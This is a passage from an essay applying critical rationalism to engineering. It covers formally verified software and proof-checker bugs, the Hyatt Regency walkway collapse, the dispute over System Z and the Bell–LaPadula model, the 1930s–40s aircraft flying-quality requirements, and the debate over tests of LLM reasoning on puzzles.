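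This is close to critical rationalism, since on their account a proof, like a theory, has to survive criticism. Two of the three, De Millo and Lipton, had also helped to introduce mutation testing. The three went too far in predicting that no automatic checker would ever report a real-life program as "VERIFIED". Checkers have since verified an operating system kernel, a compiler and several distributed systems, so that prediction has held up less well than the point about informal requirements.

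The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee what a program running on a computer will do, because the running program is a physical cause of physical effects. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal. They said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had promised one, and compared the letter's signatories to religious zealots.

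In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, published in September 1989, the logician Jon Barwise tried to sort out the dispute between Fetzer and his critics. He noticed that the more thoughtful critics agreed with Fetzer on the main point, that a proof is about a mathematical model of the program and the computer, and whether the real computer fits the model is usually an empirical question. Barwise quoted John Dobson and Brian Randell, who had written that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly "can never be proven, only falsified". Fetzer and his critics still disagreed about how much this matters. Fetzer thought there was little to gain from trying to guarantee a program's reliability. Barwise replied that the same gap separates every mathematical model from the world, and that models of computers are better than most.

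Barwise had the stronger argument. A proof can establish that the requirements R follow from the conditions E and the design D, which Staples writes as [E(x, a); D(a)] ⊢ R(x, a). It can't establish that a particular machine was built to the design or that the conditions hold where it runs, so engineers have to test those separately. Proof therefore does less than Hoare hoped, but it still greatly reduces what engineers have to test. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on software written by AI agents, similarly concludes that a sound proof can remove the risk of accepting a program that violates the written requirements under the model, though the requirements or the model may still be wrong.

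### Bugs in verified software

If this is right, the bugs in verified systems should lie mostly outside the proved parts. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which is notoriously difficult to get right when messages go missing or servers crash. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

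| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disks | 11 | A server assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't. |
| Verification tools | 3 | An ill-timed signal from the operating system could make a tool accept incorrect programs. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out a duplicated request twice. |
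| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols. They also reviewed known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many protocol bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the contrast with the unverified systems suggests that the proofs prevented protocol bugs.

One bug in Chapar shows how a system can be faulty even though its proof is correct. Chapar's servers sent each other updates by a method that sometimes delivers a message twice, but the algorithm assumed a reliable network. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. The proof assumed conditions E, in which no message arrives twice, and the real network did not meet them. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool that mainly checks the boundary between proved and unproved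 code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

More recent work has found the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post by kirancodes, describes an attack on lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Its main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, would not know that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million runs in total, and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. It also found that a 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes made lean-zip run out of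 memory and crash. The code that read the listed size had never been verified.

Users can easily overestimate how much of a product the proofs cover. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, which advertises formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that stopped the messaging app Signal from decrypting some data. CE Labs responded that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputes this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). Even if CE Labs is right, Signal still failed to decrypt some data, so it would help if makers of verified software clearly marked which files the proofs cover.

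Sometimes researchers can extend a proof to cover the gap. Differential privacy is a mathematical method of publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Its proofs assume exact numbers, and an attacker could exploit the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic to defeat the method. Lean (2026), a presentation from the developers of the Lean language, describes SampCert, an implementation that uses whole numbers and comes with over 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon uses it in a commercial service. The proof now covers the arithmetic, but Amazon still has to trust the tool that translates the proved program into the one it runs.

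A model can also contain an error that the real system doesn't have. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), a model checker found seven apparent defects in a system that makes transfers. The researchers had to reclassify one of the seven after an experiment on a working test version of the system.

### Claims that no test could establish

Theoretical computer science studies what computers can do in principle and how many steps it takes. Researchers settle claims in this field by proof, because the claims usually cover programs nobody has written. For example, any method that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. A single method that always needed fewer would refute this claim, but timing existing programs could not establish it.

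The Collatz conjecture concerns a very short program that takes a whole number above 0, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. The conjecture is that this always reaches 1. By July 2026, computers had confirmed it for every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, but mathematicians still considered the question open. That month someone published a supposed disproof in Lean. Lean's proof checker accepted it, as did a second, independently written checker. Three days later a researcher traced the result to a flaw in Lean's checker, and a corrected version was available the next day. Brossard (2026) showed in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the flaw also allowed a "proof" that 0 = 1.

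A proof checker is a program too, and people can test it by trying to make it accept something false. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another successful attempt. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text returned nothing according to its logical definition, but returned the whole text when compiled and run. The mismatch produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The trick worked only in proofs that rely on Lean's compiler, and Lean can list a proof's assumptions, including trust in the compiler.

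Trail of Bits recommends more work on alternative checkers. Such checkers should help, but two checkers had already accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Like the redundant programs of 1986, separately written checkers may not fail independently.

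## Finding out what a failed test has refuted

When the sorting program returned 1, 2 for the list 2, 1, 2, the tester still had to find out whether the program or the test script had dropped a number. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in physics experiments. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to knowledge in general, so the difficulty is called the Duhem–Quine problem.

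*Critical rationalism and engineering* points out that a failed test has more possible explanations in engineering, because the artefact or the requirement may be wrong, as well as the theory or the measurement.

### Staples's classification

Between an artefact and the people who use it there are usually two documents, a design and a specification of the requirements. Staples classifies failures by asking which neighbours in this chain disagree. People also have to understand the documents and the situation, so he adds four kinds of misunderstanding:

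| What should agree | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Artefact and design | The artefact does not behave as the engineers predicted from its design. The theory or the measurement may be wrong, but more often someone built the artefact incorrectly. |
| Design and specification | Even a perfect copy of the design would not meet the specification, perhaps because the engineers miscalculated or used a theory outside its limits. |
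| Specification and actual use | The artefact meets the specification, but the specification leaves out something that users need. |
| Actual use and what people think they need | Drivers ask for a steady throttle when they need a steady speed. |
| What people need and what they write down | The written rules for a secure computer permit an insecure one. |
| Design and the builder's understanding of it | The builder thinks that two ways of hanging a walkway are equivalent. |
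| The builder's understanding and the artefact | The builder knows what to do, but a weld cracks. |

In the 1980s, John McLean described an imaginary computer, "System Z", that obeyed every rule of the leading formal model of computer security yet let any user open any file. System Z was only a description, so nobody could blame the flaw on a builder or an instrument. Specialists argued fiercely over whether it was a counterexample, and eventually reformulated the requirements.

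Aircraft designers took longer to find a similar fault. In the 1930s, new aircraft met the written stability requirements but handled unexpectedly badly. The requirements limited slow oscillations and ignored quick ones. Researchers compared the aircraft's stability with measurements of what pilots experienced, including the forces on the joystick, and found that the slow oscillations had little to do with how well a plane seemed to fly. In 1943 the requirements changed to limit quick oscillations. The researchers found the fault because they directly tested the link between the specification and actual use.

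### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto a crowd. The official report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), gives the death toll as 113. US Deadly Events' *1981 — July 17, Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse, Kansas City, MO* gives it as 114.

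The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the approved drawings, steel rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beams to the second-floor beams, with a nut under each beam. Each nut would have supported part of only one walkway. During construction, the steel fabricator drew two sets of rods instead, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and another from those beams to the second floor. The nuts under the fourth-floor beams then had to support both walkways.

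Two people are hanging from one rope. If the lower one lets go of it and grabs the upper one's ankles, the rope carries no more than before, but the upper person's hands carry both of them.

The investigators calculated or measured the following figures, in pounds for each connection between a rod and a beam:

| | Continuous rods, as first drawn | Two sets of rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Load the designers had to allow for | 20,300 | 40,700 |
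| Strength expected under the building code, with its safety margin | 33,900 | 68,000 |
| Estimated actual strength | 20,500 | 18,600 (average) |
| Highest estimated load that evening | 11,500 | 21,400 |

Of the 21,400 pounds, 18,900 came from the walkways' own weight. The connections could barely hold up the walkways when they were empty.

The walkways that collapsed matched the new drawings, which the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped as reviewed. The collapse therefore refuted an engineering theory, the claim that walkways built to the revised design would carry a crowd. Staples instead treats it as a case of builders who misunderstood the design, because they wrongly thought that two sets of rods would do the same job as one.

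The collapse did not refute the original design, because nobody had built it. Marshall and colleagues tested that design separately, using replicas in a laboratory. They concluded that it would have carried the load that evening, but its connections had only about 60% of the strength expected under the code. The claim that the original design met the code was therefore also false, and people might never have found this out without the collapse. The third-floor walkway, which hung from its own rods, stayed up even though its connections were also too weak to meet the code.

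The investigators also had to consider bad workmanship and dancing, but neither could explain the collapse. The steel met the required standard. The main welds on the beams were shallower than the welding code required, but extra tack welds probably made up for this. Someone dropping heavily onto their heels would have added less than 375 pounds to the load on a rod.

### Cracked welds and the wrong requirement

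Workmanship did matter at the Kings Bridge in Melbourne, which failed in 1962 because some of its joints had cracked immediately after welding. A bridge with cracked joints does not match its design, so its failure does not refute the claim that bridges built to that design will carry their traffic. But if competent welders using the specified steel would have produced the same cracks, the fault would lie in the design. Investigators can test this by having other welders weld the same steel.

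The requirement for the early throttle clamp for cars was itself wrong. The clamp matched its design and did what drivers had asked for, so an engineer could have tested it against that requirement for years without finding a fault.

### A dispute over AI reasoning

In computing, researchers may disagree about whether a failure lies in the program or in the test. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported tests of "reasoning models", language models that write out their working before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make larger or smaller, and a simulator checked every move.

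In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

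One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five disks and almost never with eight or more. It failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. The models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, though they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

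This conclusion depended on several auxiliary assumptions, including that every puzzle had a solution and that the models had room to write it down. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, challenged both.

Lawsen was right about the first, because River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure, and the revised paper leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

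The second objection, that the full answers were too long to write out, is weaker. A move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The models could write 64,000 tokens, which is enough for 12 disks but not for 13, and eight disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen corrected an earlier calculation that had put the limit much lower, and argued instead that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move usually came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. Shortening an answer would explain why moves are missing, but not why a move is wrong.

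Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this very accurately, though Lawsen admits running too few trials. The result shows that the models knew the method, but the length of the answer may not have been the problem, because the program also keeps track of the disks, which the models previously had to do themselves.

Apple's own follow-up experiments have a similar weakness. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a method for solving each of two puzzles and saw no improvement, which they took as evidence that the models could not even follow instructions. The method for the Tower of Hanoi gave the steps, but the method for the other puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places, was a trial-and-error search through the possible moves, so the models still had to work out which moves to make.

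Language models normally choose each token partly at random. In another, cleaner experiment, the researchers removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, and it failed at eight disks, where it had previously succeeded 18.2% of the time. Random choice had therefore not caused the failures.

### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the two objections separately in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. This is evidence against the output limit being the main cause of failure, although the new format may have made the task harder in another way, since the model had to work out its next moves afresh from each position.

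The River Crossing puzzles given to Gemini all had solutions. Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzles are easier than they sound because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. Gemini's success shows that it could write a long, repetitive answer correctly, but is little evidence of its ability to search for a difficult one. It also solved the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve, so that failure was not common to all reasoning models even in 2025.

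In these experiments, it is still hard to tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of where the pieces are. *LEAD* (2026) separates these mistakes by giving the model the best strategy and asking it to write the new position after every move, so a wrong move and a wrong position show up as different errors.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that on long repetitive tasks the models' reasoning does not collapse at all. Small inaccuracies build up until one of them changes the answer. Their formula for a model's accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of small errors, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to:

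accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here c is the length of the task. If r were 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so adding two disks could reduce accuracy from 98% to 22% without any sudden change in how the model works.

Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with the results of about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of their eight tasks well and failed completely in one case. The good fits do not establish the cause, because a version of the formula that treats the small errors as unrelated to one another fitted about as well as their preferred version.

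Newer models do better. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%, and both did much better at River Crossing than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro passed, and every model failed nearly all the Sudokus. Stronger models have since replaced both, and these results do not show whether the new ones fail these puzzles too.

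The study also repeats some of the problems of 2025. It uses "collapse" for any answer that is incomplete or that the checking program cannot read, so a formatting mistake can look like a failure of reasoning. The published procedure for verifying solutions to the checkers puzzle accepts a jump over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid.

Together, these experiments are good evidence against the claim that the models of 2025 could reliably write out long solutions without tools. They are much weaker evidence for a fundamental barrier, because the models differed so much from one another and nobody has settled what causes the errors.

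### Narrowing down the suspects

Researchers who control the whole system can usually narrow down what a failed test has refuted. Take the earlier claim that repeating failed database lookups cuts a web service's failed requests by at least 90%. Suppose 1,000 requests fail without repeats and 300 fail with them, though the claim allows at most 100.

The researchers should first repeat the run with the same recorded traffic. If the next two runs give 95 and 90 failures, something they have not controlled is varying, and they need to find it before they judge the claim.

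If they get about 300 again, they should check the instrument. They can give the failure-counting program 50 requests that they forced to fail and 50 that they know succeeded, and see whether it reports 50 failures. An oracle needs the same kind of test. Giving Utsho and colleagues' checking procedure a few illegal jumps would have shown that it accepts some of them.

Next they can change one assumption at a time. They might replace the real database with a stand-in that refuses every lookup for exactly half a second and otherwise answers promptly. If failures drop to 80, they should suspect the real database's behaviour. If they had also reduced the traffic, they would not know which change had caused the drop.

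Changing one thing at a time is slow when there are many possible causes. If a program has had 16 changes since it last worked, researchers can find the change that introduced the fault in four runs by testing the version halfway through and repeatedly halving the range that remains. If two changes cause the failure only in combination, the search will identify the later one, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the earlier one played no part.

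The stand-in only gives the researchers reason to suspect the real database, so they still need an independent test. They can time the interruptions with a separate monitor, whose readings do not depend on whether repeating lookups works. If the interruptions last 0.9 seconds, the claim's conditions did not hold, so the 300 failures do not refute it. If the interruptions are short enough and the other assumptions pass their own tests, the researchers have good reason to judge the claim false.

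Even the monitor's clock could be inaccurate, but the more independent checks the researchers make, the more things would have to be wrong for the claim to still be true.

### When the artefact no longer exists

Accident investigators often cannot repeat the test, because the accident has destroyed the artefact. *Critical rationalism and engineering* quotes the engineer Henry Petroski, who called failure analyses "hypotheses heaped on hypotheses". Investigators may also need a different theory from the one the designers used, since the designers' theory may be at fault. Software failures are easier to repeat, because an investigator can run an exact copy of the failed program on the same input if someone has kept both.

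The Kansas City investigators had to reconstruct the load and the strength separately. A court order at first allowed them only to look, photograph and measure, but they later got permission to weigh the fallen spans and cut out samples. The spans were about 8% heavier than the drawings implied. Witnesses disagreed about the size of the crowd, but a television crew had filmed parts of the walkways minutes before the collapse. From the film, Marshall and colleagues took 63 people as a credible upper limit for both walkways together.

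The debris also indicated that the collapse had probably begun at the eastern end of the middle beam. The rods along the west side were bent and those along the east side were not, so the eastern connections had failed first, and the damage was symmetrical about the middle beam. The connection there was not the most heavily loaded, but all six were so close to their limit that any of them could have failed first.

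To estimate the strength of the connections, the investigators built replicas and loaded them until they broke. By this estimate, two of the six connections were slightly too weak to hold up even the empty walkways, though they had done so for about a year. The replicas might therefore have been weaker than the originals. The investigators checked this with three tests on parts from the debris. The results were within or close to the range they expected from the replicas, but towards the top, and the steel in the original beams was slightly thicker than in the replicas.

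## Repairing or abandoning a refuted claim

Suppose the auxiliary assumptions behind the claim about repeated lookups have all passed their tests, and the service still fails 300 requests where the claim allows at most 100. The researchers accept that the claim is false and have to decide whether to repair or abandon it.

When a claim is refuted, a scientist would normally change the theory, in this case by working out when repeating lookups falls short. *Critical rationalism and engineering* adds two options for engineers. They can change the requirement, if users would be content with a 70% cut, or change the design, perhaps by buying a faster database. Engineers often do more than one of these at once. Changing the requirement is reasonable if the users agree to it, but quietly lowering the target only hides the failure.

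Engineers can also change an artefact so that the theory fits it better. For example, if a theory of car suspension ignores friction, they can build a suspension with less friction. More often they stay close to designs that have already worked, or use another theory to argue that a new design doesn't differ from those in any way that matters. Staples notes that before the Tacoma Narrows bridge fell, engineers argued both for and against it in this way.

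### Good and bad repairs

Without Popper's rule against ad hoc rescues, an astrologer could declare after every wrong prophecy that astrology was never meant for that case. Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos applied the rule to a series of theories, each a repair of the one before. He called a repair theoretically progressive if it predicts new facts, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions succeed.

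A bad repair of the claim about repeated lookups would add "except on databases like the one in the failed test". This accounts for the 300 failures but predicts nothing new. Lowering the claimed cut from 90% to 60% is no better, because any result that refutes the weaker claim also refutes the original.

A good repair could start from what happens when the database comes back. At 500 requests a second, a half-second interruption leaves 250 requests waiting to try again, and the fixed pauses make many of them do so at the same time. In the first tenth of a second, the database receives 50 new lookups and 100 repeated ones, three times the normal load. For the next three tenths, the load is still at least double. If the database can handle only 700 lookups a second and refuses the rest, it will refuse some requests on their last attempt. By a rough calculation, 29% of the requests that would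 have failed without repeats will still fail, which fits the observed 300 in 1,000.

The researchers can then limit the claim to databases that can handle three times the service's normal traffic. This also narrows the claim, but the explanation behind it has new consequences. The remaining failures should all come within a second of the end of an interruption, and halving the traffic on the same database should eliminate nearly all of them. Neither result follows from the bad repair. If 30% of the failures remain at half the traffic, the new repair is wrong too.

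Astronomers have tried the same kind of repair with opposite results. In the nineteenth century, they found that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. They kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, counts this as a success that strengthened Newton's theory. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers proposed another unknown planet, which they never found. That repair was theoretically progressive, because it predicted where the planet would be, but not empirically progressive. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

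Lakatos called such a series of theories a research programme. Its theories share a hard core, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravity, which researchers agree to keep while they alter the auxiliary assumptions around it. The programme is progressing as long as its repairs predict new facts and some of the predictions succeed. It is degenerating if researchers only explain away results that contradict it. Maxwell objects that researchers using this method can tell which of two programmes is better only long afterwards. Lakatos admitted this, but an engineer who has to choose a design this year can't wait that long. She can at least decide in advance which new prediction to test and how many failed repairs to allow before she tries something else.

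Narrow claims do less harm in engineering than in science, because engineers don't always need a general theory. The sorting program that drops repeated numbers may still sort every list that has no repeats, and a company could safely use it on customer numbers, which never repeat. The restricted claim is useful, but nobody has learned anything new by making it. Staples adds that a theory becomes harder to use with each exception, so engineers will probably abandon it for an equally well-tested theory with fewer exceptions.

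### Do engineers use false theories?

Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics. Popper counted it among the false formulae that engineers use, but granted that these "may be excellent approximations". Staples treats such formulae as claims with a stated accuracy and scope, and says it would be irrational to rely on a theory known to be false.

The formula for momentum is a simple test of both positions. Newton's value is mass times speed. According to relativity, the true value is larger by this factor:

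1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. For a car at 30 metres a second, the difference is about 5 parts in 10¹⁵. It reaches 1% at about 42,000 kilometres a second.

Newton's formula for momentum is false if it is supposed to be exact at any speed, as Popper wrote. But the claim that it is accurate to within one per cent below 40,000 kilometres a second is true as far as anyone knows, as Staples maintains. Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the requirement. In Newton's physics all good clocks keep the same time, which is accurate enough for running a railway. But the clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. A radio signal travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so the satellites' designers have to use relativity.

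Popper and Staples would trust the same calculations, and they disagree mostly about what to call "Newton's theory". But Popper also wrote that nobody can refute a theory that people use merely as an instrument, because a failure only shows where it doesn't apply. Staples points out that this seems to contradict Popper's remark that engineers' formulae are known to be false. If an engineer states beforehand where the theory applies, a failure within those limits refutes her claim. Staples's account therefore leaves engineers more open to criticism than Popper's does, which a critical rationalist should welcome.

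It can be hard for an engineer to know the limits within which a theory works. For Newton's mechanics, she can now calculate them from relativity. An engineer in 1850 knew only that the theory had worked at every speed anyone had tried, and had to guess that it would work at higher ones. Engineers still have to guess how far many formulae found by experience will hold, so the stated scope of such a formula is also a conjecture and needs its own tests.

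Engineers also can't avoid the problem by using only the latest physics. Maxwell observes that each new theory in physics has shown its predecessors to be false. He expects today's theories to be shown false too, partly because general relativity and the standard model of particle physics don't form a unified theory.

### Living with anomalies

An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with a theory. Mao and colleagues object that Popper treated every anomaly as a refutation. They cite the philosopher Larry Laudan, who claimed that nobody had ever named a major theory that had no anomalies, and Lakatos, who wrote that theories exist in an "ocean of anomalies". If one anomaly were enough reason to abandon a theory, scientists would have had to abandon nearly all of them.

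This criticism of Popper is partly mistaken, because he required a reproducible effect, not just a stray result, to refute a theory. But many of the anomalies that Laudan and Lakatos had in mind were reproducible. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory and measured the discrepancy repeatedly, but they went on using the theory for more than fifty years. They were right to, because it was extremely accurate almost everywhere else and nobody had a better one.

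Part of the objection therefore survives. Judging a theory false and ceasing to use it are different decisions, and the second depends on what else is available. But the objection doesn't show that the theory was true, or that the anomaly didn't count against it. Software companies routinely make both decisions. They release programs with a list of known bugs, each of which refutes the claim that the program meets its specification, and withdraw a program only if a bug is serious enough. Popper's rules are still useful here, because a company that records a bug as a failure is more likely to fix it than one that has explained it away.

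### System Z

A requirement can also be wrong because people have written down something other than what they need. Lakatos studied a similar problem in mathematics, using Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

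Mathematicians could exclude the hollow cube by insisting that it is not a real polyhedron. They could stretch the concept of a polyhedron to include it and accept 4 as a good answer. Or they could restrict the formula to solids without hollows. Lakatos thought they learned nothing by excluding the cube. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed the same responses in the dispute over System Z, the imaginary computer that obeyed a security model yet let any user open any file.

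Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula had developed the model in the 1970s, in work for the US Air Force. It describes a computer as a series of states, and a state is secure if it meets three conditions:

- Nobody is reading a file above their own clearance.
- No program is reading one file while writing to a less secret one, since it could copy secrets from the first to the second.
- Every access is on a list of permissions.

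UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which a program running at "High" requests write access to a file marked "Low", and the system refuses. The slides also cover the model's Basic Security Theorem, which states, roughly, that a system that starts in a secure state will stay secure if no change introduces or leaves in place an access that breaks the conditions.

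In 1985, McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the theorem was not a reason to trust the model, though many specialists had taken it as one. McLean replaced the condition on writing with roughly its reverse, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the altered model. The theorem shows that a system keeps whatever property its designers call "secure", but not that they chose the right property.

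Staples dates System Z to that paper, but McLean first presented it in an electronic newsletter in June 1986. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) gives the full definition. System Z starts in a secure state and has only one operation. When anyone asks for access to a file, it lowers every user and file to the lowest level, adds the permission to the list, and grants the access. If a user with no clearance asks for a top-secret file, the file becomes unclassified and the user reads it with permission. All three conditions hold, so the system is secure by the model's definition.

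Some specialists refused to count System Z as a counterexample, and Good (1986) reports in *The Foundations of Computer Security* that they dismissed it as "stupid" and "bizarre". Good replied that the fault lay in the criteria that accepted such a system. Others said the model had always implicitly forbidden changes of security level. McLean answered that the published model contained no such condition, and that one of its published example rules changed a file's level.

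Bell stretched the concept, arguing that the model had only ever covered three aspects of security and that users sometimes want to lower every level. For example, soldiers who carry a computer near enemy lines may need to destroy its secrets before they are captured, so their system overwrites every file and then marks them all unclassified. This is a real use, but it supports McLean's case as much as Bell's. The soldiers' files are harmless because the system has erased them, and Bell concedes that the model doesn't show the erasing. The model therefore can't distinguish the soldiers' computer from one that leaks its secrets.

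Both men also proposed adding a condition. Bell suggested that levels should never change, or should change only when someone with the authority to change them asks. McLean thought a complete ban would make most systems impractical. Bell's second version is a good repair by Lakatos's standard, because it forbids something the old definition allowed, and testers can check a real computer for violations. McLean's own proposal restricted changes as well as states, so that a system could not alter levels and grant a new access in the same step. He admitted this was still too weak. A system could lower a secret file's level while nobody had it open, and let someone without clearance read it later.

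Bell argued that System Z showed only that he and McLean defined security differently, and that McLean had mistaken his own intuition for a standard. That is a fair defence of the model as a tool for analysing designs, but not of the US Defense Department's criteria for certifying computers. McLean quotes those criteria as stating that checking a design against this kind of model "can effectively protect classified or other sensitive information", and System Z is a counterexample to that claim. McLean concluded that there may be no single definition of security, and that specialists should work out what it means for each application.

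### Flying qualities

The aircraft requirements of the 1930s had a similar fault, but the counterexamples were real aircraft. After a gust, an aircraft can oscillate slowly, gaining and losing speed as it dips and climbs. NASA's *Journey in Aeronautical Research*, a memoir by the engineer Hewitt Phillips, says one cycle usually lasts a quarter as many seconds as the airspeed in miles per hour, or about 50 seconds at 200 miles an hour. An aircraft can also oscillate quickly, with its nose bobbing every few seconds while its speed hardly changes. The requirements limited only the slow oscillation.

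For years designers came close to excluding the case. Staples describes them as "in some sense in denial", though they also had more urgent problems, such as speed and range. Then Edward Warner, a consultant on the DC-4 airliner, drafted requirements for how an aircraft should handle and asked for flight tests to check them. The tests showed that several requirements needed revision. Robert Gilruth, an engineer at the government's Langley laboratory, later tested 16 aircraft of different types and compared his measurements with the pilots' opinions.

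Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1943) replaced the limit on the slow oscillation with one on the quick oscillation. The new limit required the motion to disappear within one cycle after the pilot moves the elevator (the control surface that tilts the nose up or down) and lets go.

Phillips's account is more complicated than engineers simply limiting the wrong oscillation. All the fast fighters he helped to test were unstable in the slow oscillation, but their pilots never noticed because they corrected it in the course of normal flying. They didn't notice the quick oscillation either, because in most aircraft it died out almost at once. Gilruth set a limit on it because the exceptions gave a rough ride in gusts and could be dangerous in a dive.

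Pilots cared much more about how the controls felt. In *Analysis and Prediction of Longitudinal Stability of Airplanes*, Gilruth and White compared several measures of stability across 15 aircraft. The measure that best matched what pilots noticed was how far the elevator has to move to change the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Gilruth's requirements also set limits on force. In a turn, the pilot of a light aircraft such as a fighter should have to pull with less than six pounds for each extra g of acceleration. Reaching the greatest load the aircraft could safely bear should take a pull of at least 30 pounds, so that nobody would do it by accident.

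Gilruth had therefore extended the concept of good flying qualities from how an aircraft moves when left alone to how it responds to its pilot. He also added conditions to the specification and removed one that had ruled out good aircraft. Engineers could test the new requirements on aircraft that had not been used to write them, whereas security specialists had no equivalent of a test pilot to settle their dispute. Phillips recalls that wartime tests of the British Hurricane and Spitfire fighters confirmed most of Gilruth's requirements. Gilruth had written that further studies might make another revision desirable.

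## Deciding how far to rely on a claim that has survived

Pilots flew wartime fighters while Gilruth's requirements were still open to revision, so someone had to decide that the aircraft were fit to fly. Engineers regularly make such decisions for other people, and *Critical rationalism and engineering* suggests that giving assurances is perhaps their most important job. An assurance is a warrant, with reasons, that an artefact will meet its requirements. But according to critical rationalism, past success never justifies a prediction, so it is hard to see what those reasons could be.

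The problem of pragmatic preference, as philosophers call it, is which theory people should prefer when they have to act. A physicist may prefer a bold theory because testing it will teach her a lot, even if it turns out to be false, but someone driving across a bridge needs a prediction that is true.

### Popper's answer and Salmon's objection

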